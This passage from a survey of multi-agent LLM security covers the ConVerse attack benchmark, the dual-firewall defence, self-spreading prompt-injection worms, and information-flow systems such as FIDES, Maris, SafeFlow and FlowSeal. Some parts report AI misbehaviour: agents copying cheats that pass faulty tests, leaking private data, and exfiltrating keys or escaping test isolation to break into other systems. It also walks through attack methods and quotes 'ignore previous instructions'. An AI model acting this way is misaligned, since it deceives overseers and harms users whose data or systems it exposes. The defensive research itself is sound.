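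Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that AgentCrypt also cannot stop whoever decrypts a result from learning it. They suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that no single record changes them much. Noise is acceptable in statistics about many people, but an appointment time has to be exact.

He and colleagues prove that part of the leakage is unavoidable. Let S be the secret, C the facts that the task forces the agent to reveal, and V everything the receiver sees. If I measures how much one quantity tells about another, then

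I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C)

The last term measures what the message reveals beyond the necessary facts. Better wording, filters and encryption can reduce it to zero, but they can't change I(S; C), the amount the necessary facts themselves reveal.

In the appointment example, S is the reason for the absences and C is their dates and times. If the treatment takes place every Tuesday at 14:30, the dates suggest the reason however carefully the assistant words its message. The user can avoid this only by changing the schedule, for example by asking the clinic for different days each week or for appointments outside working hours.

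## Receiving messages from agents that may be hostile or compromised

In the clinic example, the assistant has sent the clinic's agent only the information that agent needs. The agent's reply goes into the same language model that holds the user's calendar and medical details, and a valid signature doesn't make the reply safe to read.

### Why a conversation is harder to defend than a web page

A web page is fixed text, and the assistant needs only facts from it, so a developer can have the assistant plan its steps from the user's request before it opens the page. Then nothing on the page can change the plan, even if the page is hostile. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, point out that planning ahead doesn't work in a conversation with another agent, because the assistant has to respond to requests that nobody could foresee. If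 a clinic's agent asks for an insurance number, for example, the assistant should normally provide it, even though the request comes from outside.

An outside agent can also change its approach after each refusal. Each of its questions may look routine, and the answers may be harmful only when combined.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark of 864 such attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. In each conversation, an assistant works for one of 12 invented users and can read that user's emails, medical history and financial records. It talks to a service provider's agent that does its job but also has a hidden goal. In 611 attacks, the goal is to extract private data. In the other 253, labelled security attacks, the goal is to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, for example by buying an unnecessary extra or cancelling an appointment.

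The attacks usually began in the second or third turn, after the agents had made some progress. In one conversation that Abdelnabi and colleagues reproduce, a travel provider's agent said it needed the user's prescriptions for a medical check before climbing and diving. GPT-5 replied with a list that included an antidepressant and its dosage.

These are the results for travel:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed |
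|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

The last column comes from the privacy tests. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The two models that leaked least also completed less of the plan, but Grok 3 completed more of it than GPT-5 and leaked less. In the travel tests, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted almost all the security attacks while still performing its task.

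Under the benchmark's strict rules, the assistant may say that a user needs a guest room, but adding that the user's parents visit every month from Vancouver counts as a leak. Some of the successful attacks therefore did little harm. Leaks of data unrelated to the task are harder to excuse. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked such data in 58% of the attacks that sought it in insurance, and in 72% in real estate.

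### How the dual firewall works

Abdelnabi and colleagues keep the other agent's prose away from the assistant because no filter can anticipate every manipulative wording. One firewall turns incoming messages into fixed fields, and another makes the user's personal data less precise before the assistant receives it.

An incoming message goes through three steps:

1. A language model converts it into fields from a fixed vocabulary, such as "price per night".
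2. A verifier made of ordinary code checks every field and deletes whatever the vocabulary doesn't allow.
3. The code replaces names with identifiers such as "hotel_1". It keeps a list of the real names and puts them back into the assistant's replies.

The vocabulary has three parts, L = (K, V, T). K is the set of permitted fields, V gives the permitted values for fields with a fixed list of options, and T gives the type of every other field. For example, a room type must be on the list, and a star rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5. There is no field for general remarks. Names are the only free text, so they need the third step. If an attacker calls a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the assistant receives only "hotel_3".

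Abdelnabi and colleagues work through a message about a trip to Berlin. A travel agent offers the Marriott Potsdamer Platz and a cheaper hotel. It then remarks that the user works in tech, asks for the employer's name because a corporate rate could save 15–20%, and asks about the user's usual travel budget. The firewall handles the main parts as follows:

| In the message | What the verifier does | What the assistant receives |
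|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 March | Accepts two valid dates | 2025-03-15 to 2025-03-18 |
| Marriott Potsdamer Platz | Replaces the name | hotel_1 |
| Four stars | Accepts a whole number from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| €145 per night | Accepts a number and a listed currency | 145.0, EUR |
| Breakfast included | Accepts a listed value | yes |
| Request for the employer's name | Deletes it, no such field | nothing |
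| Possible saving of 15–20% | Deletes it, no such field | nothing |
| Request for the travel budget | Accepts a yes-or-no field | budget confirmation needed: yes |

The assistant never learns that anyone asked about the employer, but it also misses the message's mention of the Marriott's spa, which the user might have liked.

The budget question gets through, so the answer depends on the other firewall, which sits between the user's records and the assistant. A language model rewrites each record according to rules for the domain. For travel, the rules allow the budget for this trip but block past spending. In another of the paper's examples, a street address becomes "Paris area", a family's names and ages become two adults and two children, and two medical check-ups become dates when the user is unavailable. The firewall keeps a strawberry allergy, because restaurants need to know about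 it, and removes passport numbers.

The model that does this receives only the raw record and the rules, not the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent can't persuade it to reveal more. The outside agent might still persuade the assistant, but the assistant can't reveal a street address it doesn't have.

Sometimes the other agent needs the exact data. In one test, a provider asks for a full address to deliver diving equipment, and the protected assistant gives only the London area. The benchmark counts this as a success, but a courier could not deliver the equipment without the full address. A real system would need a separate way to send these details, such as a form that ordinary code fills in after the user has approved the booking.

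### What the firewalls achieved

Across the three domains, the share of attacks that succeeded fell sharply:

| Model | Privacy attacks, before → after | Security attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% → 10.2% | 60.4% → 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% → 16.8% | 10.7% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% → 10.2% | 23.9% → 1.0% |

The finished plans were generally as good or better with the firewalls, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to process. In the privacy tests, however, GPT-5 completed 91.5% of the required parts of the plan with the firewalls, compared with 96.6% without them.

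Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested each firewall separately, using GPT-5 on travel:

| Protection | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less precise personal data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Fixed fields only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Fixed fields alone stopped nearly all the security attacks. (The gap between 1.1% and 3.3% is about two attacks.) They also protected privacy better than the firewall designed for that purpose, because they kept improper questions from reaching the assistant. A developer who can build only one of the two firewalls should build the one for incoming messages.

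In another comparison, a filter that either passes or blocks each item of personal data let 67.3% of privacy attacks succeed, compared with 5.5% for the dual firewall. The paper attributes the difference to making data less precise instead of just blocking it. But the simpler filter had no protection on incoming messages, so it is fairer to compare its 67.3% with the 29.3% in the table.

### What still gets through

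If an agent falsely offers a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night, the verifier will accept the price because it is a valid number. The firewall may make this fraud harder to notice, because it removes the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest comparing prices with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones. Ordinary code would have to look up the price, since the assistant knows the hotel only as "hotel_1".

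The verifier also can't check whether the conversion was accurate. It catches only errors of form, although the paper says it catches any error the language model makes in the first step. If the model writes 45 instead of 145, the field is still valid.

About three quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded involved real products the user didn't need, mostly in insurance. An unnecessary add-on fits the vocabulary as well as a useful one. In the remaining quarter, the assistant made the mistake without outside influence, for example by emailing holiday details to a manager who only needed to know that the user was unavailable.

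Each domain needs its own vocabulary and data rules. Claude Sonnet 4 derived them from sample conversations of two users per domain, which produced between 112 and 217 fields. It used only harmless conversations for the vocabulary, because examples of attacks might have added fields such as a full medical history. For the data rules, it also used attacks to determine what to forbid. The rules worked almost as well for new users. With GPT-5, 9.1% of privacy attacks on new users succeeded, compared with 6.4% of those on the users whose conversations had shaped the rules.

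The clinic would need only a small vocabulary: times, the doctor, and yes-or-no fields for the documents the patient should supply. A compromised clinic agent could not pass on an instruction to send the whole calendar, because no field could hold it. Negotiations and joint programming need much more free text, so the approach offers less protection there or loses more of the content of the agents' messages.

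Details that are vague individually, such as a region, a family size of four, a rare allergy and wheelchair use, may also identify someone when combined.

The tests probably make the design look more secure than it is. The attacking agent was told to give up after a few turns when the assistant resisted. A real attacker could study the vocabulary and build an attack entirely from valid fields.

### Instructions that tell agents to pass them on

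An injected instruction is more dangerous if it also makes the agent send it to others. It then behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated this in a controlled test with email assistants and called their worm Morris II. The assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved old ones when drafting new ones, so a stored message could make them copy its text into outgoing mail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant.

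Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that instructions can also spread when agents write to each other directly. Zha and Wang (2026) point out in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that neither attack survived from one session to the next.

Many newer agents keep notes, settings and task lists in files that the software loads into the model at every start. An outside message that gets an agent to edit such a file can influence the agent long after the conversation ends. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in an isolated network. In 63% of 2,250 trials, the agent saved the message's instruction, carried out its harmful part after a restart and passed the instruction on. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. In a further 90 trials, no agent had removed the instruction after five restarts.

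Zha and Wang found the same weakness in three agent frameworks, and an instruction also spread from one framework to another. Both models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, so Zha and Wang concluded that the weakness lies mainly in the software around the model. The wide range in *AgentWorm* suggests that the choice of model matters too.

### Defences against spreading instructions

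The easiest defence to add is a written warning, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and then promote to others, including harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and harmful ones, such as AI supremacy. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to these ideas. Harmful ideas also spread less easily than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 didn't adopt AI supremacy at all.

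Written rules worked less well in *AgentWorm*. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% on the four models tested. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data and not as instructions lowered it to 53%, and explicitly banning the agent from changing its own settings at the request of outsiders lowered it to 37%. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the gap between the studies. The ideas in *Mind Viruses* often came with conspicuous talk of consciousness and resonance, while the attacks in *AgentWorm* imitated routine set-up instructions. A warning is easy to add, but a deployer shouldn't rely on it.

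Zhang and colleagues also tested two controls that OpenClaw already includes. One restricts the commands the agent can run. The other is a sandbox, a sealed environment whose files the software discards after each session.

| Protection | Saved the instruction | Carried out the harmful part | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

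Restricting commands stopped the damage but hardly affected the spread, because an agent can edit a file or send a message without running a command. An operator might not notice that a restricted agent was infecting others. The sandbox prevents the agent from making lasting changes to its settings, whatever the model outputs. But the researchers measured whether the agent passed on instructions in a fresh conversation, so the result doesn't rule out forwarding during the session in which an instruction arrives.

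Few people seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 50 configuration files on GitHub from active installations or users' backups, and none of them turned it on. Most of the backups required a login, but a login doesn't protect against a message that arrives through a permitted channel.

Discarding every change is a high price for an agent that should learn from its work. Zha and Wang propose a more selective defence. They describe the attack as a sequence:

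outside content enters a file → the model reads the file again → the agent takes a high-risk action

High-risk actions include sending messages to other agents, running commands and changing lasting memory. Breaking any link stops the sequence, so the defence breaks a different one for each kind of data:

- The agent can't change files that define its identity and rules. Only an administrator can, through a signed update.
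- The software won't load an ordinary file with outside content into the model while the agent is able to take high-risk actions. Ordinary code may still check the file, for example for formatting errors.
- New memories go into a waiting area. The software moves one into permanent memory only if it has an approved form, source and scope, carries little authority and has an expiry date. The model can suggest a memory but can't approve it.
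- After the model reads an outside message, the agent can still summarise or analyse it, but high-risk actions are off or need approval.

In tests on one framework, these measures blocked every attack that the researchers had demonstrated. The researchers also prove that no instruction can complete the sequence if the software checks every read and every high-risk action, tracks outside content across sessions and starts from a clean state. They report that normal work continued undisturbed, but give no figures for wrongly blocked actions or delays.

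The last measure would interfere with the clinic appointment, because after reading the clinic's confirmation, the assistant has to message the employer's calendar agent, which is a high-risk action. Asking the user to approve every such message would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant. Zha and Wang allow ordinary code to lift the restriction by validating the content or extracting limited data from it. The fixed fields of the dual firewall could do this. If the assistant receives only a verified date and time, it hasn't read any outside prose and can keep its normal permissions.

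### A spread calculation

A defence doesn't have to stop every attempt to end an outbreak. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an instruction tends to spread if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that it infects the agent it meets. With k contacts, the number of new cases per case is

R = k × p

Suppose an infected agent contacts six others and each accepts the instruction with a probability of 30%. Then R = 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. One case leads to 1.8 new ones, those to 3.24, and the tenth generation has about 357. If a filter stops a share f of the attempts, the outbreak dies out when

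1.8 × (1 − f) < 1, so f > 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.444

The filter therefore has to stop more than 44% of attempts. Barely passing this threshold still allows a fair amount of damage. When R is below 1, one initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself:

| Share of attempts stopped | New cases per case | Average total from one case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | keeps growing |
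| 50% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 1.2 |

Reducing an agent's contacts from six to three has the same effect as a filter that blocks half of the attempts to pass on unwanted data. A deployer can do this by letting agents message only the agents they need for their work, or by isolating suspicious agents.

If 63% of attempts succeed, as in *AgentWorm*, and each agent has five contacts, as Zhang and colleagues assume, each compromised agent would compromise 3.15 others on average (R = 3.15). A filter would have to stop more than 68% of attempts to bring R below 1. Under Zhang and colleagues' strictest written rules, 37% of attempts succeed, so R would be 1.85 and the instruction would still spread.

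The simple model leaves out several things that make outbreaks worse, including repeated attempts by an infected agent. With three independent attempts per contact instead of one, the chance of acceptance rises from 30% to 66% (1 − 0.7³), and the filter has to stop about 80% of attempts instead of 44%. In *AgentWorm*, allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate with DeepSeek V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

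The model also treats each filter decision as independent. If every agent uses the same filter and the same language model, a wording that gets past one will probably get past the others. A filter that catches half of all possible wordings might then stop one outbreak completely and have no effect on the next. Averages also hide agents with many contacts, such as a company's help desk or a popular account on Moltbook.

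Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. In a small team, an infected agent soon runs out of new contacts, and people may notice strange messages. Agents also reword what they pass on. In *Mind Viruses*, some ideas kept spreading but became milder with each retelling. For example, a call for AI supremacy turned into a promise to be resourceful.

The simple model ignores the fact that operators can clean infected agents, so Zhang and colleagues included cleaning in a projection for 40,000 agents. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round of contacts, about 95% of all agents would still be infected in the long run, and even at 50%, between 37% and 58% would be. Cleaned agents in this projection can be reinfected by the same instruction, so an operator has to fix the vulnerability as well as restore the files. The percentages are not forecasts, because the projection assumes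 that agents mix randomly and that humans do not intervene beyond the cleaning.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad behaviour can spread even if no message contains an instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The rules prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna.

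Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat afterwards helped surprisingly little. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats before other agents saw them, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) still cheated. That experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so it isn't clear how many of the 59 would have cheated without seeing an example.

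A likely reason is that agents learn a method from the record as well as what the system permits. Labeling the code "rejected" withdraws the permission but leaves working code for them to copy. A filter for injected instructions wouldn't help either, because the code contains none. Removing rejected work from shared memory seems safer than labeling it, although Vaid has not tested this. He recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

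Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Placement also mattered, since a note in the shared record, above the honest agent's own code, had almost no effect.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents tested cheated. So spread on this scale depends heavily on the task, a fact the paper's abstract doesn't mention.

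It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. He cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting each task with a new agent therefore removes most of the effect, at least when the notes don't include the cheat.

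## Labelling data and enforcing the labels as it moves between agents

Most of the defences described so far check one message at a time, as it leaves one agent or arrives at another, and keep no record of where its content came from. If the user's assistant reads her medical file and later includes part of it in a message to her employer, nothing in the message shows where that part came from. Information-flow control adds this record. Software attaches a label to data when it enters the system, copies the label to everything made from that data, and checks the label before each send or tool call. MNC's contracts apply the same idea to messages that a developer has foreseen.

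### Secrecy, integrity and the rule for combining them

Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of data labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Each piece of data has a label, and an ordering of the labels determines where the data may go. If a ⊑ b, data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. The simplest secrecy ordering is public ⊑ secret, which allows public data into a secret file but keeps secret data off a public page.

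An integrity label records how far the source of the data is trusted. The labels are ordered trusted ⊑ untrusted, so a trusted sentence may go into an untrusted document, but untrusted text may not fill a field that requires trusted data, such as the account number for a payment.

When software combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

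(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A summary of a medical file and a stranger's email is secret because of the file and untrusted because of the email. In a lattice, any two labels have exactly one combined label, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. When data with different lists is combined, only readers on every list may read the result, as in AgentCrypt.

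Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. Its reference monitor checks two conditions:

- **Secrecy:** everyone who would receive the data is on its list of permitted readers.
- **Integrity:** an action with consequences, such as a payment, rests only on trusted data.

A monitor can stop leaks only through the channels it checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent needed human approval to run many commands that could send data out, but not to run "ping", which tests a connection. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent put secret keys into the address it pinged, and the address lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

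Shared services can also become unguarded paths between agents. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, OpenAI had isolated its agents' test runs from each other but let them all use one service for downloading software packages. The agents used this service to communicate between runs and to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### A diagnosis passes through three agents

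In the appointment example, suppose the user's medical file has a label that permits only her and the clinic to read it. Her assistant starts with only her request, which is trusted and not secret.

| Step | Permitted readers | Recipient | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the diagnosis in the medical file | User, clinic | User's assistant | Allow, and put the same label on the assistant's context |
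| The assistant sends the diagnosis to the clinic's agent | User, clinic | Clinic | Allow |
| The clinic's agent confirms a scan on Tuesday at 14:30 | User, clinic | User's assistant | Allow, and mark the assistant's context as untrusted |
| The assistant tells the calendar agent that the user is out on Tuesday for a scan | User, clinic | Employer | Block |

The monitor blocks the last message because the employer is not a permitted reader. Unlike a filter, it checks the label rather than the wording, so it would block even a vague hint. It would also block the message under the integrity rule, because the assistant has just read text from outside and reserving time in a work calendar has consequences.

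As with MNC's contracts, only the clinic's own monitor can enforce the label on what the clinic's agent passes on.

### Why a model's output inherits every label

Suppose the assistant instead writes "out on Tuesday from 14:00 to 16:00", which is all the calendar agent needs. The monitor blocks this message too. The assistant's context contains the diagnosis, so everything the assistant writes has the diagnosis's label.

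If a conventional program adds two hours to the start of an absence, its code shows that the result depends only on the start time. A language model blends its inputs, so nobody can reliably tell which of them shaped a given sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that every output depends on every input:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ …

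As an agent works, its label can therefore become stricter but never looser. This is called label creep, and eventually the agent can hardly send anything to anyone.

A system can reduce the number of labels a response inherits by estimating which inputs mattered. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone. The new response is about as good and inherits fewer labels. The assistant could still write the absence message without the medical file in its context. But the appointment time would keep the label from the clinic's confirmation, so someone would still have to permit its release to the employer.

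### Keeping labelled data away from the planning model

FIDES avoids much of the creep by not showing the data to the model that plans the agent's steps:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the label of the model's context, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can use the name in a later tool call, for example to send the reason for the visit to the clinic.
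4. The software inserts the real content just before the call, and the monitor checks the label of the call and of each piece of content.

The assistant could thus pass on the diagnosis without reading it, so its context would stay free of the label. If the assistant needs information from hidden content, it can query an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. For example, that model could read the clinic's reply and return one of the three times the user offered.

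Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted prompt injections. The completion rates below are averages that weight the four areas equally, from runs without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
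| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, and hiding data let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The policy made many of the remaining failures unavoidable. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule is designed to prevent.

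Two choices in the test's design limit what the zeros show. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a deployer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. They also hid only untrusted fields from the model, not secret ones, and left out the fixed-form answers, so the benchmark didn't test the two features that would help most with the appointment.

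FIDES also tracks only the data, not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant asks for time off only when a test result is bad, the request reveals the result even though it contains no text from the file. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) prevents this leak by having the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. Software then checks both the data in each step and the conditions that decide whether the step happens. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%.

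SPA also keeps labels on stored data. In its main example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number is still labelled untrusted when the agent retrieves it, so the software rejects the payment. Memory that several agents share needs the same protection, because an agent that reads an unlabelled note can't detect that another agent copied it from a hostile website.

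### Labels from message fields, models and ranks

In FIDES, the tools supply the labels, but three systems for teams of agents get them in other ways. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on the structure of messages, *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model assign labels, and *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents and information by security level.

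| System | Source of the labels | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Tools label each field they return | Code checks every tool call |
| Maris | Each message type has fixed fields, and policies name the protected ones | Code checks every tool call, and every message separately for each recipient |
| SafeFlow | A model labels the request, and code adds labels for risky tools | Code checks the whole workflow before releasing risky actions |
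| AgentSafe | Agents and information have numbered security levels | Code compares levels, while a language model and a text-similarity score judge messages |

Agent frameworks commonly send each group chat message to every agent, whether or not that agent needs it. Maris instead treats the broadcast as a separate message to each agent, so it can mask protected fields for some agents and not others. In one test, a hospital's data analyst agent looks up patients for a screening campaign. The outreach agent needs their names and phone numbers, but the supervisor and epidemiologist agents don't, so Maris masks the protected fields for those two.

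Without Maris, a compromised epidemiologist agent obtained patient data in 80% of runs just by reading the chat, and in 75% when it also asked for the data. In a travel test, a hotel agent received passport details and other data meant for the flight agent in every run. With Maris, all these rates fell to zero, and the agents still completed every task. The checks added about 5% to the running time. Each scenario had only 20 tasks, all run on GPT-4o mini.

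The policies can also refer to time. One blocks messages to patients unless an agent has looked them up within the past hour:

message at time t is allowed only if a lookup took place between t − 3,600 s and t

Maris avoids label creep because it doesn't track what the model has read. For the same reason, it would miss a phone number that an agent writes into an unprotected text field. It therefore suits messages made up of dates, names and numbers better than messages that allow free text.

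SafeFlow is designed to catch harmful requests that look innocent once a planner has split them into steps. Suppose a user asks a team of agents to read a configuration file and email the access token in it to an outside address. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the text and a third sends the email. None of these steps looks suspicious alone. SafeFlow carries the label "credential access" from the file through the rewritten text to the email. It holds the email back until it has checked the whole chain of steps.

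SafeFlow's standard set has seven labels: two for protected sources, four for risky actions and one for attempts to override instructions. Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the average completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 95.0% to 90.6%. When only three labels followed the data from agent to agent, 22.8% of attacks succeeded. Much of the protection therefore comes from passing labels on.

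The remaining failures have several causes, including missing links in the record of who passed what to whom. The main difference from FIDES is that a language model decides what counts as sensitive. If the model overlooks something sensitive at the start, the code has no label to pass on. Attacks designed to hide the evidence succeeded in 20.9% to 24.5% of cases, and one way of disguising the original request raised the rate to 32.3%.

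AgentSafe has a more basic problem. Its stated goal is that only agents with a high enough level can access sensitive information, but its rule for messages is

level(sender) ≥ level(receiver)

In a clinic, this rule would let the doctor's high-level agent send a diagnosis to the low-level reception agent, but stop the reception agent from writing to the doctor's. This is reasonable for integrity, because it keeps less trusted agents from influencing more trusted ones, but secrecy requires the opposite rule. Another check compares the sender's level with the message's level, so it also doesn't test whether the receiver may have the information.

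According to the paper's abstract, AgentSafe stops more than 80% of attacks. After 50 turns, it stopped that many in only three of the eight combinations of attack and dataset. In the test closest to a leak of private data, the share of attacks stopped fell from 81% after five turns to 55% after 50. Without AgentSafe, it fell from 34% to 28%. The experiments used simulated data and models from 2024 or earlier.

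### When the model decides whether a rule applies

Many privacy defences are instructions to the agent's own model. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that such defences can't be secure, because the model judges each request based on a conversation that the attacker helps to write. Even strict instructions fail if the attacker can keep the model from noticing that they apply.

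They tested this on an elaborate prompt that told the agent to check the identity of anyone requesting information and then wait for the data owner's consent. Earlier attacks had obtained at most 3% of the protected facts. Three new ones did much better without any injected commands:

- **A shared page (52.2%).** The attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a joint document. The agent sees this as teamwork, not as a request for information.
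- **A clean-up job (75.6%).** The attacker lists true and false facts and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves are the true ones.
- **Two channels (43.8%).** An email asks the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells it to write down the details there.

In the appointment example, a curious colleague could list five possible reasons for the user's Tuesday absences and ask her assistant to "tidy up" the list.

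FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' alternative, uses code to decide when an agent's action needs checking. Each protected record has a label naming its owner, taken from sources such as email sender fields and document permissions. A program intercepts every tool call that writes or shares anything, whatever the agent believes it is doing. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is not yet approved, the program sends those records and the draft to a separate language model. That model never sees the conversation and may answer only "safe" or "blocked".

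FlowSeal reduced the three leak rates to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the elaborate prompt. Without the program that intercepts tool calls, the shared-page attack again obtained 28.4% of the facts.

A language model still makes the final judgement on unapproved recipients, so FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality holds only if that model makes no mistakes. The attacker can no longer send messages directly to the model but can still influence the draft it reads. Shim and colleagues also note that someone could spread one fact over several drafts that each look harmless.

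They extend their criticism to FIDES, stating that its language model does all the policy enforcement. This is wrong, at least for the design that Costa and colleagues describe, in which code checks the labels before every tool call. The criticism does apply to AgentSafe's judgements about whether a message is legitimate, and to SafeFlow's use of a model to assign labels.

### Label creep in simulated networks

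How agents are connected also affects how far labels spread. Suppose four agents at a clinic communicate through a coordinator. When the records agent sends a diagnosis to the billing agent through the coordinator, the coordinator's context is labelled secret. If the coordinator later relays a question about parking to the calendar agent, that agent's context becomes secret too. If the records agent had sent the diagnosis directly to the billing agent, neither the coordinator nor the calendar agent would have received the label.

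In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulation without language models. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. They divided the calls among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call or received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task. They then ran the tasks on different networks and in many different orders.

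They count a tool call as lost if it introduces secret data or happens while the agent has the secret label:

utility loss = calls with the secret label / all calls

Some loss is unavoidable because the sensitive calls themselves count towards it. The researchers therefore also calculated the excess loss, the loss beyond that of an ideal network in which agents have a direct link exactly where the task requires one. The table shows the excess loss with five agents and four sensitive calls. The link counts follow from the shape of each network, including the coordinators that a star and a hierarchy need.

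| Network | Excess loss | Links with 5 agents | Links with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh, every agent linked to every other | 0 points | 10 | 190 |
| Ring | about 3 points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy | about 4 points | 7 | 22 |
| Star | about 5 points | 5 | 20 |

Five points correspond to one additional lost call in a task of 20. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between density (the share of possible links that exist) and utility loss was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always loses less. Nine networks are a small sample, but the correlation is plausible because with more direct links, fewer agents handle data that is only passing through.

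Denser networks lose less utility but take more work to secure, because someone has to monitor each link. Dividing the work among more agents also reduces the loss, because each agent sees less, but the number of links in a mesh grows with the square of the number of agents.

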